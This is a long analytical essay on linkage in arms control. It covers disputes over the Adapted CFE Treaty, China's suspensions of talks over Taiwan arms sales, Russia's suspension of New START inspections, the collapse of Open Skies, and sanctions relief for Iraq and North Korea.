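In the case of conventional forces in Europe, the parties disagreed about whether the disputed matter was outside the treaty at all. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, so limits for two blocs no longer made sense. On 19 November 1999, at an Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) summit in Istanbul, thirty states signed an Adapted CFE Treaty with separate ceilings for each country. It would take effect only when all thirty had ratified it.

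At the same summit, Russia agreed with Georgia to close the Russian bases at Vaziani and Gudauta by July 2001 and to negotiate over two others, at Batumi and Akhalkalaki. It also promised to withdraw all its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002. Those forces were in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of eastern Moldova, where they guarded a large Soviet ammunition depot and served in a peacekeeping force.

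Russia closed Vaziani on time and removed its treaty-limited heavy weapons from Moldova in 2001. But Georgia disputed Russia's claim to have closed Gudauta, which lay in the separatist region of Abkhazia. Withdrawals from Transnistria stopped in 2004 after Moldova rejected a Russian plan for settling the conflict. Belarus ratified the Adapted Treaty in 2000, Kazakhstan in 2003 and Russia in 2004. NATO governments said they would not ratify it until Russia had fulfilled the Istanbul commitments.

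NATO held that the troop commitments were part of the bargain. Thirty governments had negotiated the treaty and the commitments together and adopted them at one summit. The joint statement by Georgia and Russia was attached to the treaty conference's Final Act. The CFE Treaty also prohibited a party from stationing forces on another party's territory without that party's consent, and neither Georgia nor Moldova consented to the remaining troops. Ratifying while they stayed would have meant accepting a breach of one of the treaty's principles.

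Russian officials replied that the Adapted Treaty's conditions for entry into force did not include withdrawals, and that NATO had added this condition after Russia signed. They considered the commitments political promises to two neighbours, not legal obligations to NATO, and argued that Russia had met those that concerned weapons covered by the treaty. They said the soldiers still in Moldova were peacekeepers and depot guards whose future depended on settling the Transnistrian conflict.

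Each account explains part of the record. The consent rule supports NATO's account by connecting the troops to the treaty, especially in Georgia, where Russia had kept heavy weapons of the kinds the treaty limited. The Russian argument is stronger for Moldova. The promise of a complete withdrawal appeared in the OSCE's summit declaration, and the parties could have put ceilings on tanks into force while a small infantry force remained in dispute. The timing also supports Russia's argument somewhat. When Clinton signed the treaty, he said he would not send it to the Senate until Russia reduced its weapons to the agreed limits in the North Caucasus, where it was fighting in Chechnya. Georgia and Moldova became the main obstacle only after NATO accepted in 2002 that Russia had done so.

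In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original CFE Treaty, and in December it stopped exchanging data and receiving inspectors. His government cited NATO's failure to ratify the Adapted Treaty, NATO enlargement, and planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania. American diplomats then proposed that NATO members begin ratifying while Russia completed its withdrawals, so that neither side had to move first. The two sides had not agreed on the details when Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, another breakaway region, as independent and kept troops in both. It then claimed that the local authorities had consented to the troops, while Georgia and NATO said that only Georgia's consent counted.

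The United States and its allies stopped carrying out their CFE obligations towards Russia in 2011. Russia left the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation the same day.

The linkage seems to have had little success. Russia closed its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki, but it handed over the last one in November 2007, four months after announcing the suspension, so NATO's ratification can hardly have been its main incentive by then. Its troops remained in Moldova. By not ratifying, NATO members had also denied Russia the adapted limits, so they had less to offer when it threatened to stop observing the old ones.

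### China's suspensions of arms control talks

China has used arms control talks to protest against American weapons sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims as its territory. In July 1991, after the Gulf War, the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council began talks on restraining arms sales to the Middle East. On 2 September 1992 George H. W. Bush, who was campaigning for re-election, announced at the F-16 factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that the United States would sell Taiwan 150 of the fighters. China stopped attending the talks, and the five never resumed them.

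The Taiwan dispute was separate from the Middle East talks, but both concerned arms sales. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States had said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese officials saw little reason to limit their own exports while it was increasing those sales. The talks were already weak before China left. The participants had not agreed on how to notify one another of sales in advance, and Bush approved a large sale of F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia that September. The F-16 sale explains when China left, but the talks might well have failed even if China had stayed.

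The pattern recurred on 17 July 2024, when Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that China was holding off on another round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan. He said China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests". Officials from the two countries had met for rare consultations in November 2023. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists the packages for Taiwan that Washington approved after that meeting. The four from December 2023 to June 2024 came to about $1 billion and included drones and F-16 parts. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing.

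DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the ministry said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere for the consultations. This was tactical linkage, because China chose to stop the talks and named a condition for resuming them, although the ministry's explanation resembled spillover. American officials defended what they called "compartmentalization" and accused China of following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control during other disputes. The United States had itself been less consistent, having broken off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

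Taiwan may not have been the main reason for the halt. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the 2023 meeting reportedly made little progress and that China has long been averse to nuclear arms control with Washington. Chinese officials argue that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first, because their arsenals are much larger. If China expected to gain little from the talks, suspending them was a small loss, and blaming arms sales put the responsibility on Washington.

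In 2026, Trump held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reports that he said in May it could serve as a bargaining chip with China. The delay offers a partial test, because it should have made China more willing to talk if the sales were the main obstacle.

An American delegation was due to meet a Chinese one in Geneva in February, according to Newsmax's *Official* (2026), though China's disarmament ambassador had said that month that his country would not join new negotiations with Washington and Moscow at that stage. Officials also met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, citing an unnamed source, says that Chinese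 officials first proposed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that senior Chinese officials denied this.

China's position on limits hardly changed. In October its foreign ministry said that asking China to join three-way nuclear disarmament talks at this stage would be unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic, according to a Reuters account in Vesti.bg's *САЩ и Китай обсъдиха възможна среща на Тръмп, Си и Путин* (2026). The ministry cited the size of the American and Russian arsenals, rather than Taiwan, as its reason.

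On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set no limits on weapons and no steps towards them. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first, which may signal flexibility or simply be an omission. The next day Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that the conditions for official three-way disarmament talks did not yet exist. A week later Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said that no separate consultations on nuclear risks were planned, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States and China had held no formal consultation on nuclear arms control since November 2023.

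This record fits the explanation based on arsenal size better than the one based on Taiwan, but the test is imperfect. Trump had delayed the package without cancelling it, and *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (Wu, 2026) reports that Taiwan was still discussing individual deals with Washington while China wanted all sales to stop. Chinese leaders could reasonably have concluded that their condition had not been met. If Trump approved the package and China then refused to talk, that would not settle the question either, because both explanations predict a refusal. Taiwan would look like a pretext only if the United States stopped the sales for good and China still declined to discuss its arsenal.

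## Inspections interrupted by sanctions and war: New START and Open Skies

China could stop its nuclear talks in 2024 by declining to meet, but a government that wants to stop inspections under a treaty in force has to refuse visits it is legally required to accept. Russia closed its nuclear bases to American inspectors in August 2022, saying that sanctions had made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Some of these obstacles were real, but they explain little of what Russia did afterwards.

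New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

### What an inspection visit requires

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Hosts who lied risked exposure because they couldn't know which missile the inspectors would choose.

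The visiting government could announce an inspection as little as 32 hours before its team landed, and the team named the base only after arriving. This left no time to arrange visas and aircraft clearances for each trip, so the two governments issued them in advance.

| What a visit needs | Who controls it | How sanctions can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The visiting government | They can't |
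| Entry visas for inspectors and aircrew | The host | Travel bans and slower processing |
| Clearance for the inspection aircraft | The host | A ban on the visitor's aircraft |
| Transit | Countries along the route | Closed airspace, stricter transit visas, trouble paying for fuel |
| Point of entry and travel to the base | The host | Very little, because the host escorts the team |

A host country can exempt inspectors from its own sanctions, but it can only ask other countries to do the same. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, Britain and Canada closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and the United States soon followed. Direct routes from Moscow to Washington cross European and Canadian airspace, so even if those governments were willing to make exceptions, a Russian inspection team needed permission from each of them before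 it could leave.

### From the pandemic to the suspension

The first interruption came in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19, not sanctions. They kept exchanging data. The lack of inspections drew little official attention, and Schneider (2022) complained in *Trust Without Verification* that the Biden administration's 2021 report on the treaty did not mention it.

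In 2021 the two sides began discussing how to resume inspections. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. It relied on a clause that permits temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*.

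The Russian Foreign Ministry gave its reasons for the exemption in *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). It said that normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and transit countries had tightened visa rules for inspectors and crews. It argued that Americans faced no such difficulties traveling to Russia, so resuming inspections would give the United States a unilateral advantage. The ministry also cited COVID-19, noting more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States. It called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it once the two sides had solved these problems.

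The State Department's spokesman replied on 16 August that American sanctions were "fully compatible" with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections (Bugos 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The two governments arranged to discuss the dispute in Cairo in late November at a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled problems in carrying out the treaty and had last met in October 2021. Russia called off the session shortly before it was due to open. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, gave both technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and said arms control was not "immune" to world events (Bugos 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*). He called the decision a postponement, but Russia then refused to set a new date.

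On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START in two ways. Russia had refused inspections, relying on an exemption clause that the department said applied only to specific conditions at specific sites. It had also failed to hold a meeting of the treaty's commission within the required 45 days. Russia rejected both findings on 8 February. *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) said that any concession on the American complaints, expressly including commission meetings, would be inappropriate until Washington changed its "hostile policy".

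President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal, records that he signed the suspension law on 28 February. Russia stopped sending the notifications required by the treaty on the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding information in return.

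### Whether sanctions kept Russian inspectors out

Russia had a better case on transit than on American visas. The complaints in its August statement were mainly about third countries, and the ministry said it had raised the closed airspace with them and received no answer. The United States first replied that its own sanctions did not prevent visits, but this did not settle what allied governments would do. A Russian plane might have avoided their airspace by flying from the Russian Far East across the Pacific to San Francisco, the treaty's western entry point, but this would have been a long detour for a team based in Moscow. The sanctions were one reason access had become less equal.

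*Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the State Department answered the transit complaint more directly in 2023. The department said that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas, that their treaty aircraft had viable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights. The visa claim is credible because the United States later announced it was revoking "existing visas" held by Russian inspectors and aircrew. The claim about routes is harder to check without knowing whether the transit countries would have let a Russian crew through.

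Russia could have tested whether the United States or its allies would block an inspection by announcing one. If they had blocked it, Russia would have had a specific violation to point to. But the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) says that Russia had given no notice of a visit since 25 February 2020, and that Washington had been ready to receive inspectors since June 2022. Russia may have thought the attempt pointless without answers from the transit countries. Still, a government that badly wanted access would probably have tried, or at least gone to Cairo to negotiate a fix.

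Russian delegates could reach Cairo without an American visa or a flight across Canada, so travel restrictions did not prevent a meeting there. The restrictions also did not stop Russia from sending data and notifications electronically, which it continued to do during the first year of the war while it kept inspectors out. Russia stopped these exchanges in February 2023, although sanctions had never obstructed them.

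Russia had also used a practical excuse earlier in 2022 to avoid an inspection under the Vienna Document, a set of European commitments on military openness that lets governments inspect one another's forces at short notice. On 10 January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect an area starting in Bryansk, near Ukraine, where Russian forces were gathering. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) records that Russia accepted the next day but cancelled on 21 January, citing COVID-19. Russia extended the pause in inspections on the day it invaded Ukraine, a month later, and in May made it indefinite, still citing the virus. This does not prove that Russia's reasons under New START were false, but it had been willing to use health precautions to keep inspectors away from preparations for war.

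The American attempt to restart inspections in August may have forced Russia's decision to stop them. MacDonald (2022), in *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, notes that Ryabkov said the trigger was an American notice of an inspection within days. She found this more believable than the complaint about sanctions, since governments can make exceptions for treaty inspectors. She thought Russia was probably worried about letting Americans into military sites while the United States was helping Ukraine fight.

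### Bases at war and converted launchers

That worry was reasonable for some bases. Russian bombers flew from Engels, an air base on the Volga, to launch missiles at Ukraine, and New START gave American teams the right to inspect the base. Ukrainian drones struck Engels in December 2022. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry alleged that Ukraine had attacked nuclear sites with American technical and intelligence help, and it called American requests to visit those sites cynical.

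The drone attacks came too late to explain the August exemption or the cancelled meeting in November. Fear of espionage could explain the exemption, but Russia applied it to all its sites, including missile and submarine bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. If Engels had been the main concern, Russia could have exempted only that base and let inspectors visit those that played no part in the war. It could also have kept sending data about its forces. Danger to its bases may have hardened Russian opposition to inspections, but it explains only part of what Russia withheld.

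An older dispute concerned launchers and bombers that the United States no longer counted under the treaty. To meet the limits, it had converted 56 submarine launch tubes for Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers so that, by its account, they could not use nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions met the treaty's requirements. It also objected that the United States had renamed a few missile silos as training silos and stopped counting them. By Russia's count, the United States had wrongly excluded more than 100 launchers and bombers. The United States insisted that its procedures complied and that Russia could examine the converted tubes and bombers.

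In March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so if Russia was right, the United States was about 100 over the limit. This dispute was about compliance with the treaty itself, and it would have existed without the war.

Russia's complaint about the launchers doesn't explain the timing. Russia raised it in 2018 and still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, and nothing about the launchers changed in August 2022. The complaint was also a reason to resume inspections and attend the commission, where Russia could press its case. Russian officials probably believed the complaint, but in 2023 they used it to support a decision they had other reasons to make.

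### Leverage over Ukraine

Russia said that its return depended on American policy towards Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry announced on 21 February that it could reverse the suspension if Washington worked towards "general de-escalation". Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, reads this as an attempt at coercion, which would make the suspension a case of tactical linkage. By suspending the treaty without leaving it, Russia kept something to offer in return for American concessions. The Polish Institute of International Affairs reached a similar conclusion in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), as did the analyst Heather Williams, who called the attempt probably unsuccessful.

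If so, Russia made a weak threat. "General de-escalation" was as vague a demand as Nixon's call for political progress in 1969. On the day of the announcement, Russia also promised to stay within the treaty's limits, so it withheld only information and gave up the threat that would have worried Washington most, a rapid build-up. The United States did not reduce its support for Ukraine in response, and officials said the suspension made that support more important.

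Bugos quotes a simpler explanation from the Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, that the treaty "is suspended because relations are bad". This would make the suspension closer to spillover, with Russian leaders no longer willing to cooperate with a government that was arming their enemy, whether or not they expected to gain by stopping. Interfax's *Suspension of Russia's participation in New START not threat to security* quotes Leonid Slutsky, then head of the Duma's foreign affairs committee, calling the suspension an "important message to the collective West". Such a message can be a protest even if Russian leaders didn't expect a concession.

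Russia probably had both motives, and their relative weight may have changed over time. Between August and November 2022, Russia was still discussing how to resume inspections, and American officials were hopeful. Practical problems and wartime secrecy could account for Russia's conduct in those months. Russian officials said the decision to cancel the Cairo meeting came "at the political level". Russia then stopped asking for the changes it had sought in August and stated conditions that no new visa or flight route could satisfy. Sanctions helped Russia justify the initial refusal, but by early 2023 lifting the travel restrictions would probably not have saved the treaty.

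### American responses and the offer to separate the issues

The United States responded in stages, first withholding its half-yearly data in March 2023 after confirming that Russia would not send its own. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about the location and status of its weapons, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, and cancelled the standing clearances for their planes. It also withheld telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights. US officials presented these steps as reversible measures to bring Russia back into compliance. The visa and clearance measures also created the kind of barrier to entering the United States that Russia had complained of the previous summer.

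Washington had sometimes linked arms control to the war. It broke off the strategic stability dialogue after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in September 2022 it said that negotiations on a successor to New START would have to wait until inspections resumed. The condition about inspections was closer to substantive linkage, since a government has good reason to ask whether its partner will honour the current treaty before negotiating another.

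By 2023 the American position had changed. Hours after Putin's announcement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was ready to discuss strategic arms limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world" (*World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*, Arms Control Today). In June, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan offered both Russia and China talks without preconditions.

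Russia turned the offer down. Its officials said that arms control was inseparable from the wider political and military situation, and in January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov publicly rejected talks as long as the United States supported Ukraine. To Moscow, the proposed separation looked one-sided, because the United States would get talks on the Russian weapons that most threatened it while continuing to arm a country at war with Russia. Washington could answer that limits on those weapons benefited Russia too, and that they mattered more during a war. Warnke had had the same disagreement with Nixon and Kissinger, and the Russian government was now taking Nixon's side.

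### What the two countries still observed

Both governments said they would stay within New START's limits. They also continued to notify each other of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notices reduce the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack, and sending them does not require either government to admit foreign inspectors.

The loss of inspections and data made the warhead limit much harder to check. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so a change to a single missile could have put it over. The State Department could not determine whether Russia had complied throughout 2022, but judged that it probably had not exceeded the limit in 2023. For 2024, the department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought it might have exceeded it slightly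 for part of the year.

Some critics thought even these judgements were too confident. Parsie cites Matthew Costlow, who pointed out that Russia had started near the limit and had since fielded missiles that could each carry several warheads. Inspections would have given analysts a declared figure to check against what inspectors saw. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all doubt, because inspectors could count warheads on only a few missiles a year.

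The department did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security. A few extra warheads would barely have changed the balance between forces of this size. The greater harm was that each government had to plan with less certainty about the other's forces, and would find it harder to tell a small excess from the start of a build-up.

Russia's choice to keep the limits and drop verification fits its interests fairly well. The United States could quickly add stored warheads to its missiles, so Russia had reason to want limits on the American force. Verification was easier for Russia to give up because the United States publishes much more about its nuclear forces than Russia does. In May 2023 the United States voluntarily released its totals, after withholding the fuller data from Russia.

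### Expiry in 2026

New START allowed only one extension, and the two countries had used it in 2021. The treaty was therefore due to end on 5 February 2026 whether or not Russia suspended it. The dispute used up much of the time available for negotiating a replacement.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that on 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, provided that the United States did the same and did not upset the strategic balance. He neither asked for a change in American policy on Ukraine nor offered to restore inspections. The proposal suggests that Russia's linkage had always been selective, making verification depend on the war while largely keeping the limits it valued out of the dispute.

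Trump said in October that the idea sounded good, but the two governments did not formally agree to it, and the treaty expired on schedule. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) marked the end of its "life cycle", and Trump called for a new, better treaty instead of an extension. Lavrov said that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This restraint was voluntary, and neither side had the right to verify it through on-site inspections.

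The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 did not restore limits or inspections. For the first time since the early 1970s, apart from short gaps between agreements, the two largest nuclear powers had no strategic arms treaty in force and were not both observing one that awaited ratification.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies ran into similar trouble without a dispute over sanctions. It entered into force in 2002 and had 34 members at its peak. Members could fly unarmed planes over one another's territory at short notice and photograph military sites, with officials of the observed country on board. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which made the flights especially useful to countries without good satellites of their own.

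A territorial dispute led to disagreement over an Open Skies Treaty rule that kept observation planes at least 10 kilometres from the border of any non-member state. From 2010 Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It had recognised both as independent in 2008, and so treated them as non-members to which the rule applied. Georgia, the United States and most other members regarded both as part of Georgia, which was a member, and held that Russia had no right to refuse the flights.

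Although the area was small, Georgia and its supporters could not easily accept the rule there without seeming to concede that Georgia had lost the two regions, and Russia could not easily drop it without undercutting its own recognition of them. Georgia stopped admitting Russian observation flights in 2012. In 2018 the dispute prevented members from agreeing on the year's quota of flights, and routine flights stopped that year across the whole treaty area, from North America to Siberia.

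The dispute over Kaliningrad was closer to the purpose of the Open Skies treaty. Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of Russia. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over it to 500 kilometres. Russian officials said a long Polish flight had criss-crossed the territory and disrupted civilian air traffic, and that the shorter distance still let observers see most of Kaliningrad. American officials replied that the treaty allowed no such limit, and that the limit made it harder to cover the territory thoroughly in one flight. Safety may have been part of the reason, but the limit also helped conceal military activity at a time when Russia's seizure of Crimea had made its neighbours more anxious to monitor its forces.

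The United States answered with its own restrictions, including a limit on flights over Hawaii from 2018. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight near a large military exercise, again citing safety. Some compromise was still possible in February 2020, when Russia let an American and Baltic flight over Kaliningrad exceed 500 kilometres. But on 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It cited the limits on flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, and accused Russia of using images from treaty flights to help target American infrastructure.

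European allies shared many of these complaints but stayed in the treaty. The United States valued the flights less than they did, because its satellites could already photograph most of what the planes could. This helps explain why it left Open Skies over restrictions on some flights but remained in New START when Russia refused inspections altogether. New START also limited Russian weapons, and its inspectors could count warheads that satellites could not detect.

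After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, its planes could no longer fly over Russia, but allies that still could might pass their pictures to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to do this and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe, but was not satisfied with their answers. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin, and Russia left that December, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

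## Sanctions that pursue more than disarmament: Iraq, North Korea and Libya

Neither Washington nor its allies had offered to lift their Ukraine sanctions in return for Russia keeping New START. With Iraq, North Korea and Libya, by contrast, sanctions relief was a large part of what other governments could offer for disarmament. But those governments also wanted other things, such as the fall of Saddam Hussein, an end to North Korean counterfeiting or justice for the victims of an airliner bombing. Each additional aim gave a ruler less reason to believe that disarming would end the sanctions.

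### When relief is worth the price

Suppose a government would gain S if sanctions ended, and giving up its weapons would cost it c. It thinks the sanctions will end with probability p if it disarms and q if it refuses. Disarming pays if

(p − q) × S > c.

Let S be 10 and c be 6 (both invented). If relief is certain after disarmament and impossible without it, the government gains 10 by disarming and gives up 6. Suppose instead that the sanctions will end only if it also settles two other disputes, and it sees a 70% chance of settling each. Then p falls to 0.49, the expected gain is 4.9, and it refuses, even if the states imposing the sanctions are fully sincere. Harsher sanctions can make up for some doubt, because raising S to 20 raises the expected gain to 9.8 at the same odds. But even the harshest sanctions won't work if the government expects them to continue whatever it does. Sanctions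 are also less effective if they seem likely to collapse anyway, because q then rises.

A sanctioned government usually has to make concessions before it gets any benefit, whereas a party to a treaty in force already has benefits it could lose. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that the steps that make a threat believable can make the promise to stop less believable. A president who recruits a legislature and foreign allies can impose harsher sanctions, but may then need their consent to lift them. Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand and keeping people who would wreck a deal out of the talks. He also thinks a government will confess more readily if it knows that its accusers already have the evidence. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that coercion needs believable promises as well as threats,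 and that such promises depend partly on a reputation for restraint.

Such promises can work even between enemies. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by threatening sanctions or force, and finds that 15 won a concession. He defines concessions loosely, including cancelled contracts and temporary inspections.

### Iraq and paragraph 22

The UN Security Council embargoed trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Council's *Resolution 687* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any nuclear weapons work. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would verify this together with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

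Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The limits on Iraq's imports depended on its policies more generally. The resolution therefore tied the most valuable sanctions relief mainly to disarmament. But because the Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed, an American or British veto could keep the embargo in place indefinitely.

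American leaders soon attached a wider condition to lifting the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam remained in power. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered at Georgetown University on 26 March 1997, Clinton's secretary of state, Madeleine Albright (1997), disagreed with governments that thought sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every Council resolution, which included accounting for missing Kuwaitis, ending support for terrorism and no longer brutalising its people. She called the evidence overwhelming that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful, and she said a change of government in Iraq could lead to a change in American policy.

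Iraq protested the next day, telling the Council in its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* that Albright's statement contradicted paragraph 22. Iraq had the better legal argument on the export embargo. The resolution's preamble mentioned a need to be assured of Iraq's "peaceful intentions", but paragraph 22 did not make them a separate test. Albright's stronger point was that Iraq had lied to inspectors for years. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, still thought it very likely that Iraq was hiding missiles, so in her view the Council was far from having to honour paragraph 22.

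On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections. In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam's government official American policy. Iraq gave way in November under threat of attack, but the dispute continued. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the American and British bombing that led the Duma to postpone START II.

### What Iraqi leaders believed

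Iraq had very little left to surrender by then. It had secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar about research into captured Iraqi records. Iraq had also destroyed many of the documents that could have shown what happened to the weapons, so it could no longer easily supply the proof that inspectors asked for.

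Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which Pauly uses extensively, show when his government gave up on sanctions relief. In August 1991 Saddam was already complaining that he had handed over everything without getting even "a piece of bread" in return. But in November 1993 Iraq accepted the long-term monitoring it had resisted for two years, apparently still expecting the Council to lift sanctions in response, which it did not do. By the end of 1995 his advisers were saying that lifting sanctions had become a political question in Washington, and Saddam described his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

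Albright spoke more than a year later, so her speech cannot have created this belief, though it probably confirmed it. A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly quotes, found that the Iraq Liberation Act deepened Iraqi suspicions and that Iraq ended cooperation in August 1998 partly because it thought the UN would never clear it. Ekéus later said that it would have been politically impossible for American leaders to lift the sanctions.

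Iraq's deceptions had also made sanctions relief less likely. Saddam's first instinct after the war was to restart work on uranium enrichment. He later changed course but hid what he had done. In August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq then released a mass of documents and admitted putting biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. It did so because Kamil's defection had made the secrets hard to keep, not because of any new offer of relief. The admissions then convinced many foreign officials that Iraq must be hiding more.

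*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the resulting trap, in which sanctions were unlikely to be lifted if Iraq disclosed more and would not be lifted if it kept denying. It adds that Saddam could not fully control his subordinates, some of whom kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate. An inspector with no political motive could have wrongly concluded that they were hiding something.

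The return of inspectors in November 2002 is hard to reconcile with the view that cooperation requires a believable promise. Iraq readmitted them under threat of invasion, although President George W. Bush had said that Saddam had to leave power. Pauly concedes that his theory fails here. A ruler facing an invasion may admit inspectors for even a very small chance of stopping it, whereas Saddam had lived with sanctions for years.

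The American statements probably did more to end inspections than to prevent disarmament, most of which Iraq had already carried out. A firm commitment to paragraph 22 would have given Saddam a reason to tolerate monitoring while the last questions were settled, though it would not have recovered the missing records or made him honest. Instead, inspectors were absent for almost four years, and foreign intelligence agencies had much less evidence to check their suspicions against before the 2003 invasion.

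### Banco Delta Asia and the Six-Party Talks

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That August it began talks on its nuclear programme with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. On 19 September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the others offered energy aid and steps towards normal relations.

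Four days earlier, the US Department of the Treasury had acted against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, the Chinese territory near Hong Kong. The department's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* said that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years and had helped circulate counterfeit dollars. The department proposed a rule to bar American banks from handling its business.

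The proposal caused damage before it became law. Radio Free Asia's *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005) described customers queuing into the street to withdraw their money. Macau's authorities took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. In December, FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, warned American banks in its *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services* (2005) that North Korean entities might be looking for banking services elsewhere. Foreign banks that valued their access to dollars also had good reason to turn away North Korean clients, so North Korea stood to lose much more than the frozen money.

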